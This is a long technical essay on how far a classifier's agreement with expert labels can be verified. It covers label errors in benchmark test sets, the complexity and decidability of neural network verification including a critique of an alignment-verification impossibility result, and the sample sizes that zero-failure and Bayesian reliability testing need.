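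The biopsy result is better evidence about the tissue, but doctors usually take a biopsy only when something looks suspicious. A test set made only of biopsied patients therefore leaves out most people whose mammograms looked normal, including some with missed cancers. The biopsy result is also a pathologist's reading. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that pathology has no perfect gold standard, and that no evidence shows their panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' diagnoses do. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* uses a consensus of three pathologists on 240 breast biopsies as the reference for an automated classifier. A high score against that reference would show that the classifier agrees with the three pathologists, but not that it can predict who will develop cancer.

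Later events may also bear on a different question from the one the experts faced. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which a local group of pathologists could not agree. Surgeons later removed more tissue, which was benign, and the patients' next mammograms were normal. These results are reassuring about cancer, but they don't show whether the original samples contained atypia, so 13 specialists examined them again.

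### Wrong labels in test sets

Even when the right answer is clear, the recorded label can be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used data sets of images, text and sound. For each example, they obtained label probabilities from a network that had not trained on it. They used these probabilities to estimate how often annotators confused each pair of labels, and flagged the examples whose recorded labels looked least plausible.

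Five online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest data sets, where Northcutt and colleagues had them check a random sample. The workers said whether they saw the recorded label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong by this standard. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches.

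Many of these errors had no simple correction. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet and agreed on the suggested replacement label for 1,428 of them. They thought that both labels applied in 597 cases and that neither applied in 293, and they reached no majority in the other 598.

The figures are minimum estimates because the workers saw only examples that the algorithm had flagged. Experts later reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images and judged 16% of them to be mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put ImageNet's total error rate close to 20%. But the experts found a clear replacement label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images, and thought that both the original label and an alternative applied to 9.1%. The error rate thus depends heavily on whether a photograph of two objects counts as mislabelled when its label names only one.

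MNIST is much cleaner, with 15 confirmed errors among 10,000 test images, but it still contains doubtful digits. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) shows a test image labelled 7 for which the network's active neurons form a pattern typical of a 1. The pattern is a reason to look at the image again, but a person still has to decide which digit it is.

Having several networks label the data would save this effort, but it is unreliable. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, examined a method that flags an input when networks disagree about it. The method missed errors that all the networks shared and flagged some inputs that the network under test had labelled correctly.

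### How label errors affect measured accuracy

For a task with two labels, a short formula relates a classifier's measured error to its true error. Let f(x) be the classifier's output, h(x) the correct answer and y(x) the recorded label. The true error is e = Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x)), and the label error is η = Pr(y(x) ≠ h(x)). A test measures only the disagreement between the classifier and the recorded labels, d = Pr(f(x) ≠ y(x)).

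With two labels, f(x) and y(x) differ exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If both are wrong, they are the same wrong label. If the mistakes are independent, the classifier alone is wrong with probability e(1 − η), and the record alone is wrong with probability (1 − e)η. Therefore

d = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

If a classifier has a true error of 0.1% and the labels have an error of 3%, the expected disagreement between them is 0.097% + 2.997%, or about 3.09%. A perfect classifier would disagree with the same labels 3.00% of the time, so nearly all of the measured error comes from the labels.

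If η is known and below 50%, we can solve for the true error:

e = (d − η) / (1 − 2η).

This correction needs a very accurate value of η. If d is 3.094% and η is 2.9%, the formula gives a true error of 0.21%. If η is 3.1%, it gives a negative error, which is impossible. An uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in η is therefore too much to detect a true error of 0.1%, even without the chance variation in a finite test.

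With more than two labels, the classifier and the record can both be wrong and still disagree, which adds at most eη to the disagreement. This is negligible when both rates are small. For MNIST, a label error of 0.15% and a true error of 0.1% would give about 25 disagreements on 10,000 images, and about 15 of those would be the annotators' mistakes.

### When the network learns the experts' mistakes

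Independence is a reasonable assumption if the label errors are random slips, which a network can't predict on new images. But many errors are systematic. Annotators are more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player", and if the same people label the training and test data, the network can learn their confusions. People and networks also both make mistakes on difficult inputs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the CIFAR-10H answers to score how uncertain people were about each image. The score was below 0.1 for more than 80% of the images, but as networks became more accurate, their remaining errors tended to be on images people were less certain about.

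For two labels, let b be the probability that the classifier and the record are both wrong. Then

d = e + η − 2b.

If the mistakes are independent, b = eη and this reduces to the earlier formula. At the other extreme, a network might reproduce every label error and make no other mistakes. With η = 3%, its true error is also 3%, but its measured error is zero. A perfect classifier would have a measured error of 3%, so the test would rank the worse classifier first.

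Without any assumption about how the mistakes are related, the true error can only be placed in a range:

|d − η| ≤ e ≤ d + η.

This holds for any number of labels, because f and h can differ only where f differs from y or y differs from h. With η = 3% and a measured error of 3.09%, the true error could be from 0.09% to 6.09%. If the measured error is instead 0.1%, the true error must be between 2.9% and 3.1%, because the classifier matches nearly all the wrong labels.

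Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such learning in real networks. They compared 34 ImageNet networks on the mislabelled images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. The large network NASNet ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 moved from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable on these images, since a network that returns the wrong recorded label can't also return the corrected one. More importantly, larger networks returned the wrong recorded label more often. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

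### Inputs on which experts split

If experts split evenly on an input, the value of h there may depend on who took part. For one biopsy in Elmore and colleagues' study, 9 pathologists chose benign, 13 chose atypia and 5 chose carcinoma in situ. The panel's answer was atypia. If the reference were the answer of one of these 27 pathologists, chosen at random, no classifier could match it on this biopsy more than 48% of the time, and exact agreement with that one recorded answer would be partly luck.

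Experts can resolve some disagreements by looking again. Krause and colleagues also compared the retina panel's decisions with the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. Of the 193 disagreements, 36% arose because someone had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and another 20% concerned marks that might have been dust or lens artefacts. Adjudication can settle many such cases, but it is expensive. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only about 0.2% as many images as they used for training, and they used the adjudicated images to choose the network's design and settings.

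Where real disagreement among experts remains, engineers can restrict the claim to clear inputs, such as those on which at least 95% of experts would give the same answer. Lee and colleagues planned for such disagreement when they built VisAlign by choosing mammals that have precise scientific definitions and look distinct. Two zoologists reviewed the choice. Lee and colleagues rejected the CIFAR-10 labels partly because a dictionary definition of "automobile" was broad enough to include trucks.

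It takes many expert answers to show that an input is clear. If each expert has an 80% chance of answering "4", three independent experts will all answer "4" about 51% of the time, so unanimity among three is weak evidence. Fifty-one experts would all answer "4" less than once in 80,000 attempts. When the classifier is in use, no experts have labelled the new inputs, so the classifier or another program must recognise which ones are clear. Restricting the claim to clear inputs also excludes many of the inputs on which errors are most likely.

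The other option is to accept a set of answers, which requires deciding how much support an answer needs. At a threshold of 20% of the pathologists, the acceptable answers for the disputed biopsy are benign and atypia. At 10%, carcinoma in situ is also acceptable, and only invasive cancer counts as an error. A classifier could then output the mildest acceptable diagnosis every time and still get a perfect score, although a patient with atypia may need extra monitoring and one with carcinoma in situ may need surgery.

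## Why not every input can be checked

The most direct way to prove exact agreement is to run the classifier on every input in the support and compare each label with the expert answer. For the four-integer task, a computer that checks a million inputs a second would get through all 16,777,216 in about 17 seconds. But every extra integer multiplies the number of inputs by 64. There are 64¹⁰ sequences of ten integers, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and the same computer would need more than 36,000 years to check them.

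### Images, their support and their labels

There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible digit images, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ images a second for the age of the universe would test roughly 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Reducing every pixel to black or white would still leave 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, about 10²³⁶.

Exact agreement concerns only the support S, which is a tiny part of all possible inputs but still far too large to enumerate. Suppose scanner noise can either brighten each of 100 pixels in one scanned 7 by one level or leave it unchanged. That 7 then has 2¹⁰⁰ versions in S, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the machine would need some 40,000 years to test them.

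Nobody could list every image in S in any case, because S has no precise boundary, and an image missing from a collection of real scans may still occur later. A proof therefore relies on a precondition, which engineers often write as linear inequalities, such as a lower and an upper limit on each pixel. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out that such conditions can't express that an X-ray shows a bone with a hairline fracture. Stricter limits exclude more of the meaningless patterns, but the proof may then not cover some images that will occur.

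Each comparison also needs an expert answer, and a faster computer doesn't reduce the work of labelling. Someone who labelled one image a second for 2,000 hours a year would label 7.2 million images in that time, so even a set the size of the four-integer task would take more than two years.

### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

Reasoning can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, max(0, x) + 1 is positive for every number x because max(0, x) is never negative, so there is no need to test individual values. For a network of ReLU units, this kind of reasoning starts from the activation pattern, the record of which units are on and which are off.

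Across inputs that share a pattern, each unit either always passes on its sum unchanged or always returns zero. The network then only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. These inputs form a linear piece, and the pieces meet where some unit's sum crosses zero.

The network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for example, has two units. When x is below 0, both are off and the output is 0. When x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. When x is above 1, both are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The fourth on/off pattern, with only the second unit on, would require x to be both below 0 and above 1, so no input produces it.

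A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and how many occur depends partly on the number of input variables. With two input variables, each unit in a single layer divides the plane along a line, so a layer of 300 units has at most 1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151 patterns, one for each piece of the plane. With 784 input variables, a layer of 300 units can produce all 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

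Extra layers can multiply the pieces too. Two units are enough to compute

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. If the result goes into a second copy of t, the output rises and falls twice and has four pieces between 0 and 1. Each further copy doubles the number. Fifty copies in a row use only 100 units and have 2⁵⁰ pieces, more than a thousand million million.

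Within one piece, searching for a forbidden output means looking for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which is a linear program and can be solved quickly. A verifier could therefore check the pieces one by one and always reach the right answer. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observe that a solver that splits the cases this way may have to solve 2ⁿ subproblems for n units. They and others had seen this growth in practice, and they judge the approach usable only for very small networks.

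### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues gave strong evidence that no algorithm can efficiently avoid going through the pieces on every network. They studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets other given linear conditions. To look for a violation, an engineer makes the output condition describe the error, such as the score for "1" being higher than the score for "7".

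This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

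The proof of hardness turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses, each offering three alternatives, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with alternatives p, q and r as

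1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r).

Each clause has the value 0 if all three of its alternatives are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network then adds up these values, so its output is 3 exactly when all three clauses hold. If X₀ and X₂ are true and X₁ and X₃ are false, the second clause fails and the output is 2. If X₁ and X₂ are true and the others are false, the output is 3. A program that could quickly decide, for any network, whether it can reach a given output could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

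The construction so far is incomplete because network inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is ½, the three alternatives in each clause add up to 1.5, every clause comes out as 1, and an unsatisfiable formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by adding units that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and requiring the result to be at most ε. But Sälzer and Lange show that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including x = ½, where the result is 0. They instead use max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance from x to ½, and require it to equal ½, so that only 0 and 1 are allowed.

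Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the theorem, which places the problem in NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the violating input as the short proof, without showing that it can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, a computer can solve a single linear program to check whether any input that produces it is a violation. Their argument also implies that if a violating input exists, so does one with a short description.

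To certify a network, a verifier has to show that no violation exists. Sälzer and Lange note that this version of the problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Here, a single violating input proves that the answer is "no", and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. There is no known general method for giving an equally short proof that no violations exist.

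The problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and it stays hard when all weights and added constants are limited to three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Tolerating some errors may not remove the difficulty either. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that deciding whether the error rate is below a threshold is coNP-complete for sufficiently expressive systems, and says a computer-checked proof of the core theorems is still in progress. Even if the claim holds, it concerns methods that must give a definite answer for every system, so random sampling can still estimate an error rate.

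### Decidable and undecidable cases

A problem is decidable if some program always reaches the right answer eventually, even if that takes impractically long. If a network takes inputs of L bits and always finishes, a program can try all 2ᴸ inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* makes this point for feed-forward networks, in which the numbers pass once through a fixed series of layers. A digit image has 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits, so if h were a program, a computer could in principle decide whether the network agrees exactly with h on all 2⁶²⁷² images. Linear properties of ReLU networks with real-valued inputs are also decidable, because these networks have finitely many linear pieces.

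The arithmetic a computer uses affects how hard verification is, but not whether it is decidable. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) covers networks that round every number to a limited number of digits. With fixed-point numbers, which keep the same number of digits after the point, verifying linear properties is NP-complete. For properties that refer to individual bits, verification is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had already shown that the bit-level problem is at least that hard.

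Alignment is undecidable for classifiers that can run for an unlimited time. Take any program M and input i, and build a classifier that first runs M on i and gives correct labels only after M stops. If M never stops, the classifier never answers, so it isn't aligned. A verifier that could judge every such classifier could also tell whether any given program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

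This argument does not apply to ordinary classifiers, which take inputs of a fixed size and run a fixed number of steps. It can apply to networks that run in a loop. For example, a language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, though a limit on the number of steps makes its behaviour decidable again. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that networks only four units wide can carry out any computation if they run repeatedly on their own output.

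*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that the question of whether a transformer accepts any input at all is undecidable for some classes of transformer when inputs can be arbitrarily long. The question becomes decidable when input length is limited, and arithmetic with a fixed number of digits has a similar effect. The four-integer transformer reads exactly four integers, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it.

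### Agarwal's impossibility result

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines these limits into a statement about any program that labels systems "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal gives every system an alignment score from 0 to 1 and counts it as aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ, for a chosen tolerance δ. The version of May 2026 considers three properties of the verifier:

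- Soundness: it certifies only aligned systems.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: it finishes in a time polynomial in the size of the system.

The first version, from March 2026, used "generality" instead of completeness. Generality meant completeness plus a requirement that the certificate cover the whole unbounded input space. The March introduction also classed false rejections under soundness, so the new terms separate the two kinds of mistake more clearly.

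Any two of soundness, completeness and tractability are easy to achieve together. A program that rejects everything is sound and tractable, and one that certifies everything is complete and tractable. For a ReLU network and a linear property, checking every linear piece is sound and complete.

Agarwal's argument that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable starts from NP-completeness. A sound and complete verifier gives the right verdict on every network, so it solves the problem that Katz and colleagues showed to be NP-complete. If it were also tractable, it would solve that problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. This step alone is enough to prove Agarwal's claim. For systems that can carry out any computation, no sound and complete verifier can exist, even an intractable one, by Rice's theorem.

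A second argument does not rely on that assumption. A tractable verifier has time for only a finite number of queries, each of which runs the network on one input and returns the output. Suppose it certifies an aligned network after querying it on a set Q of inputs. Someone can construct a second network that gives the same outputs on Q and wrong outputs elsewhere. The verifier receives the same outputs from both networks, so it also certifies the second and is therefore unsound.

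This argument works only for a verifier that learns about the network through queries. The March version argued that a verifier sees finitely many outputs because it runs in polynomial time. But a verifier that reads the weights can solve a linear program over a whole piece, and so quickly reach a conclusion about infinitely many inputs. In the May version, the second theorem assumes a verifier that only queries outputs. Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a classifier that depends on a single threshold θ. The assumption matters here because a verifier that can read θ can decide whether the classifier is aligned. Even without reading θ, a verifier can decide with one query at 0.05, unless θ is exactly 0.05.

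A verifier that can only query the four-integer network must test all 16,777,216 inputs before it certifies exact agreement, because the network could be wrong on any input left untested.

### Can identical networks differ in alignment?

The March version also included an argument based on the claim that two networks can give the same output on every input and still differ in alignment. The argument started from the fact that swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves every output unchanged. Agarwal reasoned that if the two networks differed in alignment, a sound verifier would still have to return the same result for both, and would be wrong about one.

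Much of the evidence for the claim concerns networks that agree only on their training inputs. For example, researchers trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end, and the agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Such an agent behaves the same as one that goes to the coin on the training levels, but differently when someone moves the coin, so the two are not identical on every input. Agarwal also cites models with equal test performance that behave differently in use, and a theory of networks whose internal goals match the intended goal only during training. In both cases, the agreement does not extend to every input.

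Another part of the evidence does concern networks that compute the same function through different internal steps. But such networks also give the same outputs on every unfamiliar input, so one can't fail where the other succeeds. Agarwal then limits the theorem to definitions of alignment that depend on these internal differences, which assumes what the theorem was meant to prove.

Two conditions of the March theorem also contradict each other. One requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes, and the other requires it to differ between networks that compute the same function. No definition of alignment can satisfy both, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. Output alignment fails the second condition by definition. Bakman and colleagues showed that networks that compute the same function may behave differently after further training, but by then they compute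 different functions.

The arguments from NP-completeness and from queries don't depend on the claim about identical networks. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, credits Agarwal with the computational limit and the limit on finite observations, but leaves out that claim.

### What the hardness results leave open

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of verification grows in the worst case as networks get larger. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify, and Großmann likewise cautions that these worst-case results needn't apply to every restricted system.

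Agarwal's March version recommends avoiding this problem by restricting the inputs to a bounded region, but a boundary alone isn't enough. Sälzer and Lange's proof for networks with one hidden layer already keeps every input between 0 and 1. A bounded region helps when few units can switch between on and off within it. If only ten can, a verifier has to solve at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs, however large the rest of the network is. Sälzer and Lange show that, for the same reason, the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

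Networks with few inputs are also easier to check, as the count of 45,151 pieces suggests. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) translates the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points in a graph into a question about a two-layer network, whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the group. Under standard assumptions, this means that the running time depends on the network's size raised to a power that must increase with the number of inputs. A network that takes five measurements as input may therefore be practical to check even when one that takes 784 pixels isn't.

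Trained networks may also be easier to verify than the networks in the proofs, whose weights were chosen to encode logical puzzles. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each and proved several properties. The verifier could ignore many units during the search, which reduced the search space by a factor of ten or more. But these networks are small, and success on them doesn't guarantee that other trained networks will be easy. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

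One can also check each output as it appears instead of checking every input in advance. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes passing every output to a judge program and replacing any that it rejects with a fallback answer that it accepts. The combined system is aligned by construction, provided the network and the judge always finish. In the four-integer task, though, the judge would have to work out the largest number itself, which would make the network unnecessary. For digits, the judge would have to be a person who reads every image.

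## What a sampled test can establish

People can't label every digit image, but they can label a few thousand. If engineers pick those images at random and a few assumptions hold, they can use the network's results to put a probable limit on its error rate across all the inputs it will receive.

### The zero-failure test

As before, let e be the classifier's true error rate. Engineers draw n inputs independently from D and compare the classifier's label for each input with the expert answer. The classifier labels any one input correctly with probability 1 − e, so it labels all n correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is at least ε, that probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

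A classifier passes a zero-failure test only if it makes no error. Engineers who want at most a 5% chance of passing a classifier with an error rate of ε or more need (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Both logarithms are negative, so solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, n is close to 3/ε. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and n is close to 4.6/ε. The last column of the table assumes that someone labels one input a second for 2,000 hours a year.

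| Error rate to rule out (ε) | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence | Labelling time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 416 years |

In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. Selling alcohol to a minor breaks the law, while stopping an adult only takes up an assistant's time, so they require zero errors on minors and then measure how many adults the software stops. They use 60 minors to rule out an error rate of 5%, 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%.

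*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the classifier has a 95% probability of being good. Suppose engineers test 1,000 classifiers, of which 100 are perfect and 900 have an error rate of exactly 0.1%. On 2,995 inputs, all the perfect ones pass and so do about 45 of the others. About 31% of the classifiers that pass therefore have the error rate that the test was supposed to rule out.

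The test is a poor way to establish exact agreement. If a four-integer network is wrong on a single input, its error rate is 1/16,777,216, and the formula requires about 50 million draws, three times the number of possible inputs. Independent draws often repeat inputs, so after 16,777,216 draws, any given input still has a 37% chance of never having been drawn. If no input is repeated, 95% confidence requires testing about 15.9 million inputs, and testing the remaining 5% gives certainty.

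### Allowing some errors

A zero-failure test rejects many classifiers that are good enough. For example, a four-integer network with 13,400 wrong inputs has an error rate of 0.08%, below 0.1%, but has a 91% chance of failing a test on 2,995 inputs.

Engineers can instead allow up to k errors. The number of errors in n independent draws has a binomial distribution, so a classifier with an error rate of exactly ε passes with probability

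Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. A higher error rate makes passing less likely, so it is enough to choose n so that this sum is at most 0.05. With k = 0, the sum is (1 − ε)ⁿ again. For ε = 10⁻³ the requirements are:

| Errors allowed (k) | Inputs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6,294 |
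| 3 | 7,752 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

The larger tests are less likely to fail a good classifier. A classifier with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes the zero-failure test 22% of the time and the test that allows ten errors 77% of the time.

Engineers must fix k, the number of errors the test allows, before the test. Suppose they plan to test 2,995 inputs and allow no errors, but see one error and extend the test to 4,742 inputs, now allowing one. Under this procedure, a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

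Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no errors when testing is cheap, because a permitted error might come from either the classifier or a bad test image. Their own simulation shows that this rule can lead to more adults being stopped. The software stops customers whose estimated age is below a cut-off, which was set just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test. With 600 simulated minors, one extreme estimate raised the cut-off to 26.9, and 71% of adults got through without a check. A separate sample of 1,500 minors gave a cut-off of 25.1, and 77% of adults got through.

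### What sampling does well

Engineers can run a sampled test without access to the weights, so the classifier could equally be a neural network, an ordinary program or a person. The number of inputs needed depends on ε and the confidence level but not on the size of the network or of its inputs, so 2,995 inputs are enough whether each one consists of four integers or 784 pixels. The worst-case running time of proof methods, by contrast, grows very quickly with the size of the network.

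Sampling also means that engineers don't have to define which images belong to S or write a formula for h. They can take envelopes at random from the sorting machine and ask people to read them. If an error rate near one in a thousand is acceptable, as it might be where a wrongly sorted letter only arrives late, an hour of labelling can be enough to check the classifier. But the labels must be more accurate than the classifier. If 0.15% of the labels were wrong, as in MNIST, even a perfect classifier would pass the 2,995-input test only about 1% of the time.

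When h is a formula, sampling can rule out much lower error rates. An exhaustive check on sequences of ten integers would take over 36,000 years. At the same speed, testing 3 billion random sequences takes 50 minutes, and if the network makes no errors on them, the test rules out an error rate of 10⁻⁹ or higher with 95% confidence. But a network with an error rate just under 10⁻⁹ could still be wrong on more than a billion sequences.

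### The cost of very high reliability

Software engineers encountered this arithmetic long before neural networks were common. Civil aircraft regulators asked for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this demand is reasonable, since a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

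In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long a test of such a system would take. It assumed a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure takes about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the software processes ten inputs a second, it must fail on no more than a fraction 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them to meet the limit.

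Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, removing six faults from a program had reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

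The other way is to have several separately written programs vote. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, then two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Measuring very rare shared failures takes as long as testing the whole system. Networks also share errors, so the same objection applies to a vote among networks.

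Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Testing a system that handles one input a day would take about 1.3 years at ten inputs a second. Many classifiers can run this fast. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, and for images that step takes most of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as a random quantity. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. Using a prior meant to represent ignorance, they found that after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

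t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another t₀ hours without failure is therefore 50%. An assessor would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before concluding that it will more likely than not run for another billion. Similarly, if every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, a classifier that has given n correct labels will get the next m all correct with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For example, after 1,000 correct labels, the chance that the next 1,001 are all correct is 50%.

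A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An assessor could accept the system after this test only if, before it began, they gave the system about a 46% chance of surviving a million hours.

Neither paper rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, though only long use showed this. One response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry forbid engineers from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so a plant needs separate safety mechanisms.

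### When test results depend on one another

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ assumes that the results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that relaxes this. Every test fails with probability e, but a failure is followed by another failure with probability r. The system then passes n tests in a row with probability

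(1 − e) × (1 − (1 − r)e / (1 − e))ⁿ⁻¹.

If r = e, the results are independent and this reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ. If r is larger, failures come in clusters, with long stretches of success between them. For e = 0.1% and n = 2,995, the chance of passing is 5% with independent results, 22% with r = 0.5 and 74% with r = 0.9. If r = 1, the chance is 99.9% for any number of tests, because all the results are the same.

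An assessor rarely knows r. Zhao and colleagues also warned that when people choose a complete prior for mathematical convenience, they add assumptions they can't justify, and these matter most when the test shows few failures or none. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³", and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives.

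Salako and Zhao apply this method to a nuclear protection system with a required failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴. In one example, the assessor is 5% confident that failures cluster and 5% confident that they alternate with successes more than chance would predict. As successful tests accumulate, the lowest justified confidence at first stays close to the result for independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero, while the standard calculation rises towards certainty. They prove that, under their assumptions, this fall eventually happens if the assessor gives clustering any positive probability.

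A simplified example with fixed prior beliefs shows why passing more tests can lower confidence in a classifier. An assessor assigns a probability of 90% to a good classifier that makes independent errors at a rate of 10⁻⁵, 5% to a bad one that makes independent errors at a rate of 10⁻³, and 5% to a bad one with the same error rate whose tests either all pass or all fail (r = 1). After 3,000 tests without error, the probability that the classifier is good rises to 94%, because the bad classifier with independent errors would probably have failed. After 100,000 it falls to 87%, and after a million it is below 0.1%. Even the good classifier would almost certainly have made an error in a million tests, whereas the bad one with r = 1 has a 99.9% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

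Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that a few isolated failures can allow confidence to grow towards certainty, because they are evidence against extreme clustering. Each further failure still adds a lot to the testing required. Salako and Zhao also show that confidence doesn't collapse if the system may be fault-free. If the assessor is 70% confident before the test that the system has no faults, and 5% confident that failures cluster, their formula has confidence levelling off at about 93%.

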